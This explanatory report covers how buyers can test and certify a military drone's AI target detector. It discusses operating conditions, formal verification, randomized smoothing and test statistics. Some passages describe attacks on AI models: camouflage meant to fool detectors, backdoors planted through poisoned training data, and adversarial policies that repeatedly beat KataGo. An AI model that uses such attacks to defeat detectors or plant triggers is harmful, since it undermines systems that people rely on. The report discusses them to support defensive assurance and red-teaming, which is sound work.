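These counts are the study's only measurements, and they are small mainly because the grids do not mix the groups. A scratched lens belongs to the wear-and-handling group and poor light to the environment group, so no row contains both. Combining all the groups would produce about 81 million situations. Removing implausible combinations reduces the counts much less, because it shrinks only the wear-and-handling grid, from 144 rows to 108. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for future work the question of which situations matter most.

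### Human descriptions and model inputs

Testing every cell of the grid can still miss conditions that affect the model, because people write an ODD in terms such as "light haze" and the model receives numbers. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, which the drone's ODD reduces to six entries that people find meaningful. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in *JSP 936 Pt 1* that AI can rely on different features of the data than a human does. The warning concerns synthetic data, but it also applies to the categories of an ODD.

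A detector may find a tank in one image and miss it in another, even when both images belong to the same cell of the drone's grid. For example, two images may both show a tank in full view on mud, 900 metres away, in haze and under a low sun. In one, the sun is behind the drone and the dark hull stands out against a pale field. In the other, the drone faces the sun, glare washes out the hull and a tree's shadow falls across it. An engineer would record the same six conditions for both images, although almost every pixel differs.

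Even levels defined by measured quantities can cover very different conditions. Haze reduces the contrast between a vehicle and its background. By a standard approximation, the fraction that remains is *e* raised to the power −3.9*R*/*V*, where *R* is the distance and *V* the visibility. At 750 metres with 5 kilometres of visibility, 56 per cent of the contrast remains, compared with 27 per cent at 1,000 metres with 3 kilometres. Both cases belong to the hardest level for distance and for visibility, but the first image keeps about twice as much contrast as the second.

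Engineers can respond by making the cells smaller or by describing conditions in terms of their effect on the image. Shahbeigi and colleagues partly take the second approach by classifying camera problems according to whether they change pixels' brightness, position or both. But smaller cells multiply the number of combinations, and nobody can list in advance every difference between images that will affect a particular model.

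An ODD written entirely in terms of pixels would also be of little use to mission planners. A commander can look up the forecast visibility, but not the contrast of a tank that nobody has found yet. The ODD therefore still needs human terms such as visibility, even though a pass in one cell is direct evidence only about the scenes the testers used. Once the drone is in the air, software that compares incoming images with tested ones can help, but it also has limits.

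### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A carmaker can use weather records to estimate how often fog occurs, because the car's weaknesses don't affect the weather. In war, an enemy who learns that the drone's detector does worse in haze can make smoke. If the smoke has the same effect as haze and covers every armoured vehicle, the detector's overall detection rate falls from 91.4 per cent to 86 per cent, however rare haze is in the climate records. The frequencies in the ODD then depend partly on the model's weaknesses, so they cannot be taken from past records.

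The British directive requires assurance outside the operational design domain, including when an enemy causes the departure, but enemy action is hard to fit into a grid of conditions. The camera study lists "malicious attacks" as a single factor that is either true or false, which would put a laser that dazzles the camera in the same category as a painted decoy.

A military ODD can also become outdated quickly because an adversary is trying to defeat it, which is not true of a list of road conditions. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, draws on experience in Ukraine to argue that rapid software changes can influence battlefield outcomes within months, while armed forces still buy platforms on a timescale of a decade. It also argues that engineering methods from cars and manufacturing can transfer to defence,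 but only after validation in contested and adversarial conditions. Fortiss offers its own tools and staff for that work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though the gap it describes is real.

Data are often scarcest for the conditions that matter most. *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, a set of proposed practices for testing military AI, gives two reasons: developers have few opportunities to collect data on military targets, and opponents act to prevent collection. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) adds that the US military may hold sensitive data useful for training but be unable to share them with the companies that build the models. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic images, but a simulated tank that looks right to a person may lack the features the model would use to recognise a real one.

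Armed forces also change what they use a system for. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The department expects similar changes for autonomous systems. For example, a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS might be bought for a minor conflict and then have to fly in a major one where the enemy denies it GPS. The gap between the conditions a product was designed for and those of military use is larger for equipment bought from the civilian market. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this gap the "military delta" and requires projects to identify it and test for any loss of performance.

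A programme could define a narrow ODD to limit the conditions in which it promises performance, but it might then exclude the missions for which it bought the system. The drone's ODD requires the sun to be at least 10 degrees above the horizon. In late December at 55 degrees north, the sun is that high for less than two and a half hours around noon, so a detector could meet its requirement in full and still be outside its ODD for most of the day.

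A narrow operational design domain (ODD) is still useful if it is accurate, because it shows commanders when not to use the system. *JSP 936 Pt 1* states that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its ODD, or free of errors inside it. It therefore requires projects to explain the operating conditions to operators and to those who accept the risk, and to constrain the system's behaviour, for example by place or time. The Department of Defense warns that commanders who misjudge these limits may use a system where it does not work or leave it unused where it would, and a clear boundary helps them avoid both mistakes.

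It also reveals the shortfall before anyone signs a contract. A buyer who sees that the drone's detector covers less than two and a half hours of a December day can pay for data and tests under a lower sun, or look for a different sensor. If neither is affordable, the operators still have the plain video, and they can follow an instruction to ignore the detector's boxes except around noon.

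## Requirements on small input changes, and opponents who ignore their limits

Two images from the same cell of the drone's operational design domain can differ in almost every pixel, so a pass on one does not guarantee a pass on the other. Machine-learning researchers have a more precise requirement, which avoids words such as "haze" altogether. It takes one image, limits how far the numbers in it may move, and demands the same answer for every image within that limit:

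*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original image, *x*′ is an altered version and *ε* (epsilon) is the largest change the requirement covers. The formula has all four parts of a checkable claim. The target is the model's answer, the modifier is the image's pixel values, the domain is every change up to *ε*, and the tolerance is zero.

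The word "every" makes this claim much stronger than a test result. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, usually from 0 to 255. If each number may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10^1,465 possible images. Nobody can test them all, so the supplier has to prove the claim mathematically, and such a proof is called a robustness certificate.

A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same under small input changes, but not that the answer is right. A detector can meet the requirement while labelling a civilian truck as an armoured vehicle, as long as it does so under every small change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a model gives the right answer and provably keeps it.

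### Measuring the size of a change

The requirement needs a definition of distance, and several are in common use. For example, an image might have four values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Change A adds 0.1 to all four values, which lightens the whole image slightly. Change B adds 0.2 to one value, which makes one lighter spot.

| Measure | What it computes | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
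| L∞ | The largest change to any value | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L1 | The sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L0 | The number of values changed | 4 | 1 |

Change B is twice as large as change A under L∞, half as large under L1, and the same size under L2. A contract that sets *ε* at 0.15 without naming the measure is therefore ambiguous, because the limit covers change A under L∞ but not under the other three measures.

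Choosing a measure means guessing how the picture will change. L∞ suits faint noise across the whole picture, while L0 suits a few dead pixels. Neither measures whether a person would notice the change or whether it alters what the picture shows.

### Proof by following the numbers through the network

One way to prove that a network meets the requirement is to work out which outputs it can produce when its inputs vary within the limit. Many networks consist of simple units, called neurons, that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For example, a toy network might have one input, *x*, that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the network subtracts both results from 1.5 to get its output. A positive output means "vehicle", so the verifier has to prove that the output is positive for every allowed *x*.

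A simple bounding method carries ranges through the network. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method finds that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the method cannot prove the requirement. But the two neurons can never both equal 1, because *x* cannot be positive and negative at once. The verifier can use this by splitting the input range at zero. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0 and the output is at least 0.5. The output is also at least 0.5 in the other half, so the requirement holds for every *x* in the range.

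With enough splitting, the verifier produces an exact answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which establish whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or return no result. Exact methods can take a very long time because each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases.

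The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. Even in a network this small, the neurons have more than 10^90 combinations of on and off. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks against ten written properties. One property is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such properties cover a whole region of flight conditions rather than small changes to one input, but the same methods can prove both.

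The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Verification has improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which the organisers run competing verification programs on the same problems. They allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, and three programs settled them all, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47. Each violation comes with a specific input that breaks the property, which an engineer can examine. Sampling might never have found such a violation, which is a fault against the written requirement but does not mean that two aircraft would collide.

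### What verification can handle in 2026

The best program in the contest, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent. It uses tighter bounds than the simple ranges above and splits cases in parallel on a graphics processor. This success rate does not apply to neural networks in general, because the participants vote on which problems to include and some proposers adjust the difficulty.

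A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. The largest in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. But some of those cases allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons cannot switch. Another set of problems uses networks rewritten so that more neurons can switch. The rewriting made the same properties harder to prove, although it did not change the networks' behaviour.

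The network most like the example drone's is a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The best program proved the required property in 66 of 72 cases. But the network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, while one frame of the drone's video contains about 6.2 million. The property is also weaker than a buyer might expect. It requires only that at least one box keep identifying the object, so a detector could add any number of false boxes and still pass. The drone's limit on mislabelled civilian trucks would need a separate property.

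Certified accuracy better indicates how useful these proofs are for image recognition. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, contributed six networks that he describes as state of the art for provable robustness. The table gives the highest certified accuracy for each setting. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 200 kinds.

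| Images | Largest change to any value (L∞) | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 grey level of 255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Ordinary networks have exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years, so developers give up a lot of accuracy to make a network's robustness provable. Some of the gap between the last two columns comes from the verifier's limits rather than the network's. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3 per cent of the images and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3 per cent. The share of images on which the network is robust is therefore between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent.

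A buyer also has to trust the verification program. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input that supposedly causes it, but a claimed proof has no equally simple check. In the contest, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases for one type of image classifier, while the next best program proved 123. The designers of that problem set had removed most cases with known violations, so the contest could not show whether the 77 extra proofs were sound. In other parts of the main track, ACT returned ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want programs eventually to produce proofs that separate software can check. The need is growing. Researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build the second-place program over two months, and although it had no incorrect results in the main track, that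 does not prove the program is correct.

### Proof by adding noise

A method called randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. It builds a new classifier around an existing one, and the certificate applies to the new one. For a given image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* (sigma).
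2. Run the original model on each copy and count its answers as votes. The answer with the most votes, A, is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the counts to estimate *p*A, the probability that a noisy copy produces A, and *p*B, the probability of the next most common answer. To be safe, take a low estimate for *p*A and a high one for *p*B.
4. Compute the radius *R* within which the answer cannot change.

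Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius, measured in L2, is:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With *σ* at 0.5, *p*A at 0.99 and *p*B at 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A closer vote, 0.6 against 0.4, would shrink the radius to about 0.13.

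The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds around the original and the altered image overlap, so most of the votes have to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes, and calculated how many of them it could lose. After a change of size *d*, answer A still receives at least this share:

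Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/*σ*)

Φ converts a position back to a probability. In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91 per cent of the votes. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent, which is the limit of the certificate. No formula can certify a larger change without more information about the model, because some classifier with the same votes would switch its answer under that change.

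Smoothing makes no assumptions about the model's design, so it works for networks far too large for exact verification. But it takes a lot of computing time, and because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all produced answer A, the highest *p*A that could be claimed with that confidence would be 0.99993. With *σ* at 0.5, the radius could then not exceed about 1.9. A drone that used 100,000 copies to certify every frame at 30 frames per second would have to run its model three million times a second.

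Adding more noise raises the radius but also obscures the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of unchanged images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. These figures are old, but the trade-off comes from the method itself.

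### How far a certificate reaches

A standard colour test image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If a change at the full radius of 1.16 is spread evenly across them, each value moves by 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.003, or less than one grey level out of 255. An opponent could instead concentrate the change. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 would allow ten pixels to change by 80 grey levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

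Haze changes an image far more than this limit allows. In the earlier example of a vehicle 750 metres away, the haze supplies 44 per cent of what the camera records. If the ground has a brightness of 0.4 and the haze 0.8, each value rises by about 0.18, or 45 grey levels. Over the whole image, the L2 distance is about 69, nearly 60 times the certified radius. The change in each value is also more than five times the largest L∞ limit in the table of certified accuracies.

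A change in viewing angle too small for a person to notice can still exceed the radius. If the camera turns just enough to shift the picture sideways by one pixel, each pixel takes on its neighbour's value. On textured ground, neighbouring values might differ by 0.05, which would make the L2 distance about 19, or 17 times the radius.

The certificate doesn't show whether the detector will work or fail outside the radius, so evidence about haze or a slight turn has to come from tests. A supplier who offers an L2 certificate of 1.16 as evidence of robustness "in battlefield conditions" has proved robustness only to changes that rarely occur on their own in the field.

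### Opponents outside the limit

The usual argument for small distances is that a hostile change must be invisible. If someone intercepts a digital image between the camera and the model and alters it, a person watching the same picture might notice a large change. This argument gives the requirement a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an opponent knows and can change.

An enemy on the ground has little reason to respect that limit. Soldiers already cover vehicles with paint, nets and branches, and these changes can be plainly visible. If a vehicle takes up 50 by 50 pixels of the test image and new paint changes each colour value by 0.5, the L2 distance is about 43, or 37 times the certified radius. The National Academies chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to attack an Air Force system even when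 its cyber defences are strong. In the chapter's best-known civilian example, researchers altered stop signs so that a model classified them as speed limit signs.

An opponent can also interfere before the model is trained. In a backdoor attack, someone plants misleading examples in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. A certificate around ordinary images would not help, because the trigger can be any size and an image containing it can lie far outside the limit. The National Academies consider it impossible in practice to test for every trigger, and recommend protecting the data, watching for unexpected behaviour in use, and employing red teams, which play the part of the enemy.

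Such teams matter because opponents adapt to defences. Many developers have reported that a defence withstood the attacks known at the time, and other researchers have then broken it with an attack designed for that defence. Cohen and colleagues cite several such cases from 2017 and 2018. They conclude that testing an uncertified defence can show only that a specific attack did not find a harmful change. The National Academies expect attacks on AI to develop as quickly as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s.

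### The Go program that kept losing

This process has been measured unusually clearly in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and, given time to search ahead, plays far better than any human. Go also seems to favour the defender, because an opponent can only make legal moves and the program has always trained against an opponent that plays to win.

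*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained another adversary, which won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and capturing the ring. This "cyclic" adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move.

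KataGo's developer responded by adding cyclic positions to its training games, and the new versions stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions. They also built a defence by alternately training KataGo and an adversary over nine rounds.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
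|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | Original cyclic | None | 100% |
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with positions from both added | Another new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
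| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |

The "gift" adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the others used variants of the ring, which an amateur player can learn to recognise. The gift adversary needed only 6 per cent of the computing power that went into training its victim, and the last one in the table needed less than 5 per cent. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and cyclic attacks beat that as well.

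The final defended version from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries, and new adversaries needed more computing power to beat it when it searched further. But a test against the known adversaries would have shown a nearly perfect record, while a newly trained one won four games in five.

These figures don't predict how often camouflage would defeat the drone's detector. The adversaries could query a copy of KataGo without limit. An enemy could do the same with the detector only after capturing a drone or stealing the model, so the National Academies recommend restricting access to models and data. But drones do get shot down, and camouflage developed against one captured detector might also work on others in the fleet. In the nine-round experiment, each adversary also beat the older versions of KataGo.

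DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two programmes on hostile inputs. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack, and measure those defences in realistic scenarios. Its researchers released or extended several public tools, including Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. Different teams can use these tools to repeat the same measurement, but the patches in a fixed set of photographs cannot be changed to attack a new defence. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team that assesses AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions.

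### Where certificates are worth having

Defenders of certificates can reply that KataGo shows why proof is necessary. Its developer could only train it against attacks that somebody had found. A certificate covers every change within its limit, including those nobody has thought of, so it holds however clever or well funded the attacker is. Its claim is also exact, so a careful reader should not mistake it for a guarantee about haze or paint.

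A requirement can also limit a change in brightness, rather than the distance between pixel values. Brightening every value of the 224-by-224 image by 0.1 produces an L2 distance of about 39, far outside the smoothing certificate, but a single number describes the whole change. Engineers can place an extra layer in front of the network that turns this number into a brighter or darker image, and then use the verifier to check every setting between −0.1 and 0.1. The verifier searches one dimension instead of 150,528, though it still has to follow the effects through the whole network.

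VNN-COMP includes problems of this kind. In one, a classifier has to recognise indoor objects while the camera moves or rotates, and the best programs proved 93 of 100 cases and found violations in 6. The movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. At 900 metres, that rotation would shift the drone's aim by 4 millimetres. In another problem, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several programs settled all 72 cases. Those proofs cover only the images the second network can generate, so they apply to real slanted writing only to the extent that the network imitates it accurately.

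The case for verification is strongest for small networks that control something. Their inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance, so engineers can describe the proven region in terms that a pilot or mission planner understands. One VNN-COMP problem concerns a controller for a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Two programs settled all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. Another set of problems covers every state in which a controller has to stay safe, so it needs no *ε*. The proofs still depend on a model of the world. The quadrotor problem, for example, uses a learned approximation of how the aircraft moves. A proof about a collision-avoidance network also assumes that the network receives the correct distance, but an enemy may be able to deceive the sensor.

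The Department of Defense recommends these mathematical methods to complement physical testing. For the example drone, a buyer could reasonably demand a proof for a small flight-control network and, if the detector is small enough to verify, a brightness certificate for it. Neither would cover an enemy who uses paint to fool the detector, so the contract would need a separate requirement for that.

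Tseng and colleagues suggest making such a requirement measurable by asking how much computing power an attacker needs to beat a system, and whether the system makes mistakes that a human would not. The drone's buyer could give a red team a copy of the detector, a fixed budget and six weeks to disguise a group of vehicles, and require the detector to find at least 85 per cent of them. The result would apply only to that team and budget, and the buyer would have to repeat the exercise with a new team whenever the supplier changed the detector.

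## What a passed test shows about untested cases

Where a supplier cannot offer a mathematical proof, the buyer has to rely on testing, which covers only some of the cases in a requirement. The example drone's detector must label no more than 1 per cent of civilian trucks as armoured vehicles. Testers can fly the drone past a few hundred trucks, but in service it will encounter thousands of others, and estimating the error rate on those from the test results requires statistics.

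### How many trucks to test

Suppose the detector mislabels a share *p* of all the civilian trucks it will meet. If each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it gets *n* trucks right in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A detector with an error rate *p* exactly at the limit of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 trucks without an error, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that a detector meets the limit. Testers lengthen the run until a detector at the limit would rarely pass. At 299 trucks, its chance falls just below 5 per cent, so a clean run shows with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, showing an error rate of at most *p* with this confidence takes about 3/*p* trials without an error.

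| Limit on mislabelled trucks | Errors allowed in the test | Trucks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The 95 per cent means that the test would pass a detector at or above the limit no more than 5 times in 100. It is not the probability that this detector is good enough, which also depends on how good it was likely to be before testing.

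The test can also fail a good detector. One that mislabels 0.1 per cent of trucks, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. With 473 trucks and one error allowed, its chance of failing drops to 8 per cent. Testers need even more trials when a detector only slightly exceeds the requirement. If its true detection rate for armoured vehicles is 92 per cent, they need about 1,300 vehicles for an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the same confidence, that the rate is at least 90 per cent.

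These figures cover one set of conditions. Repeating the 299 trials in each of the 729 combinations in the drone's grid would take 217,971 passes, or about two years of flying day and night at five minutes per pass. Even the detector with an error rate of 0.1 per cent everywhere would fail the test in about 188 combinations by chance. A programme can save flights by pooling combinations, but only by assuming that the detector behaves similarly in all of them.

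### Trials that add nothing new

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second yields 300 images of a truck, one more than the zero-error test requires. But these images are not independent trials, because they all show the same truck with the same load in nearly the same light. Replaying the video adds no evidence, because the model would produce the same outputs.

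The drone's requirement counts each vehicle once per pass rather than once per frame, but it still counts repeated passes over the same vehicle as separate trials. Suppose a crew flies past each of ten trucks 30 times. If the detector's mistakes depend entirely on the truck, the crew has run ten independent trials rather than 300, and a clean result supports an upper limit on the error rate of only 26 per cent. Changes in light and angle mean that the later passes add some evidence, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing what causes the detector's mistakes.

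Tests at a range also reuse the same ground, so a developer's model may learn it. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, recommends denying developers access to test locations when they collect training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises US defence evaluators to use a completely new test set whenever a developer has seen the old one.

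Even if each retest uses new trucks, a supplier whose detector fails can keep retraining it and trying again until a version passes by chance. If every version has a true error rate of exactly 1 per cent, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and it is more likely than not that at least one of 14 versions will pass. The buyer therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

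### An average that depends on the traffic

The calculation also assumes that the test trucks are a random sample of the trucks the detector will meet. Suppose that 2 per cent of the trucks in a test carry long logs that stick out over the cab. The detector takes the logs for gun barrels and mislabels 40 per cent of these trucks, but only 0.2 per cent of the others. The army then sends the drone to a forestry region, where half the trucks carry logs. For every 10,000 trucks, the expected results are:

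| Setting | Errors on trucks with logs | Errors on other trucks | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80 of 200 | About 20 of 9,800 | 0.996% |
| Forestry region | 2,000 of 5,000 | 10 of 5,000 | 20.1% |

The detector's error rate is 0.996 per cent in the test, which meets the 1 per cent limit, but it is about 20 times higher in the region. The software and its accuracy on each kind of truck are the same in both cases. Testing more trucks in the original proportions would only measure the 0.996 per cent more precisely.

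If the testers recorded the loads, they could report the two error rates separately, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends for different input conditions. A commander could then work out the overall rate for any region. This detector meets the limit only if trucks with logs make up no more than about 2 per cent of traffic. But this method works only if somebody has noticed that the load matters, and there would be no error rate for a load that was never tested.

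MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that evaluators may not know the range of inputs in use or how often each occurs, and that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. The 95 per cent confidence figure does not include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation in which trucks were sampled.

### Why aircraft testers can fill in the gaps

Aerodynamics lets engineers predict where an aircraft's safe limits lie, so testers can fly near those limits and infer that the untested conditions between them are safe.

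The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing says on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope. It adds that "the absence of an underlying theory" makes this difficult for machine learning. The office calls for repeated testing that continues after fielding and for greater use of simulation.

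Even conventional software lacks the continuity that engineers rely on in physical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, not because a measurable stress becomes too great. An engineer can make a beam stronger than its expected load requires, but a program often has no equivalent safety margin. Engineers could at least read the code for the drone's battery rule to find where its behaviour changed.

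Porter and colleagues also warn that testers of learned components may vary the wrong factors. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road. A self-driving car trained and tested there might learn to detect the rise, pass every test of finding the road's edge, and then drive off a cliff. Testing more road widths and speeds would not reveal the mistake, because neither factor controls the car's decision.

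They recommend that testers build a model of what drives the system's decisions and try to disprove it. For the drone, testers might propose that the detector relies on the shape of the hull, predict its answers for vehicles with the hull partly covered, and then check those predictions. A correct detection that the testers did not predict also counts against their model, since it shows they do not understand when the detector works. The model gives testers a basis for inferring results between test points, but only as far as it has survived such checks.

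### From a safety target to an error rate

The commanders set the drone's 1 per cent limit by judgement. Pai shows how engineers can instead derive a model's permitted error rate from a safety target for the whole system. In the taxiing aircraft discussed earlier, the learned component may miss a "No Entry" sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the component confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6, so it misses the sign when the model fails on 7 or more.

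If the model misses each image independently with probability *m*, the chance of missing the sign is:

*P*(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *m*ⁱ · (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The component just meets the target when *m* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which reduces the chance of missing the sign to about 5 in 100,000. So a model that fails on one image in ten can be part of a much more reliable component.

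This result depends heavily on the images being independent, and successive images of the same sign are not. In the worst case, glare lasts for the whole approach and the model misses either all 12 images or none. An average miss rate of 0.1 per image then means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements. Engineers must verify the component with realistic image sequences. This is a fair defence, but it means the per-image rate alone cannot serve as acceptance evidence. Testers must also count missed signs, and they need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than 2 in 10,000.

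Pai separately calculates how many images engineers need to estimate the model's average error rate:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the permitted error in the estimate and *δ* is an upper limit on the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets *ε* at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* at 0.001. With these values, the formula gives 26,393 samples. It overstates the number needed because it holds for any distribution of inputs, but the samples must still be independent, so engineers cannot count 12 images of one sign as 12 samples.

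For future work, Pai proposes splitting the model's total error rate into two parts:

Total error = robustness error + generalisation error

The robustness part would cover failures caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs, and the generalisation part would cover failures on other inputs the model did not see in training. Both kinds of failure would count towards the 0.124 limit, because a missed sign is equally dangerous whatever the cause. This would connect robustness to a safety target, which few robustness requirements do. Pai has not yet worked out how to measure the robustness part.

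A model could also meet a combined limit despite a serious weakness. Suppose engineers allow 0.04 for robustness errors and expect water droplets on the lens to affect 5 per cent of images, with no other abnormal inputs. The model could fail on 80 per cent of the affected images and stay within its allowance. If droplets affected half the images, the same failure rate on those images would alone raise the overall error rate to 0.4. Engineers therefore need to set a separate requirement for performance when droplets are present.

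### When the permitted failure rate is tiny

Running a few hundred or a few thousand trials is feasible for many requirements. But showing a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and some safety-critical systems have much stricter targets.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour flight, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to observe a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

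Finding and fixing faults along the way does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair record of one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Speeding up the tests helps most with systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

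Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test implies about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and a system runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 1 per cent chance of running another 100,000. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Testers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the system less.

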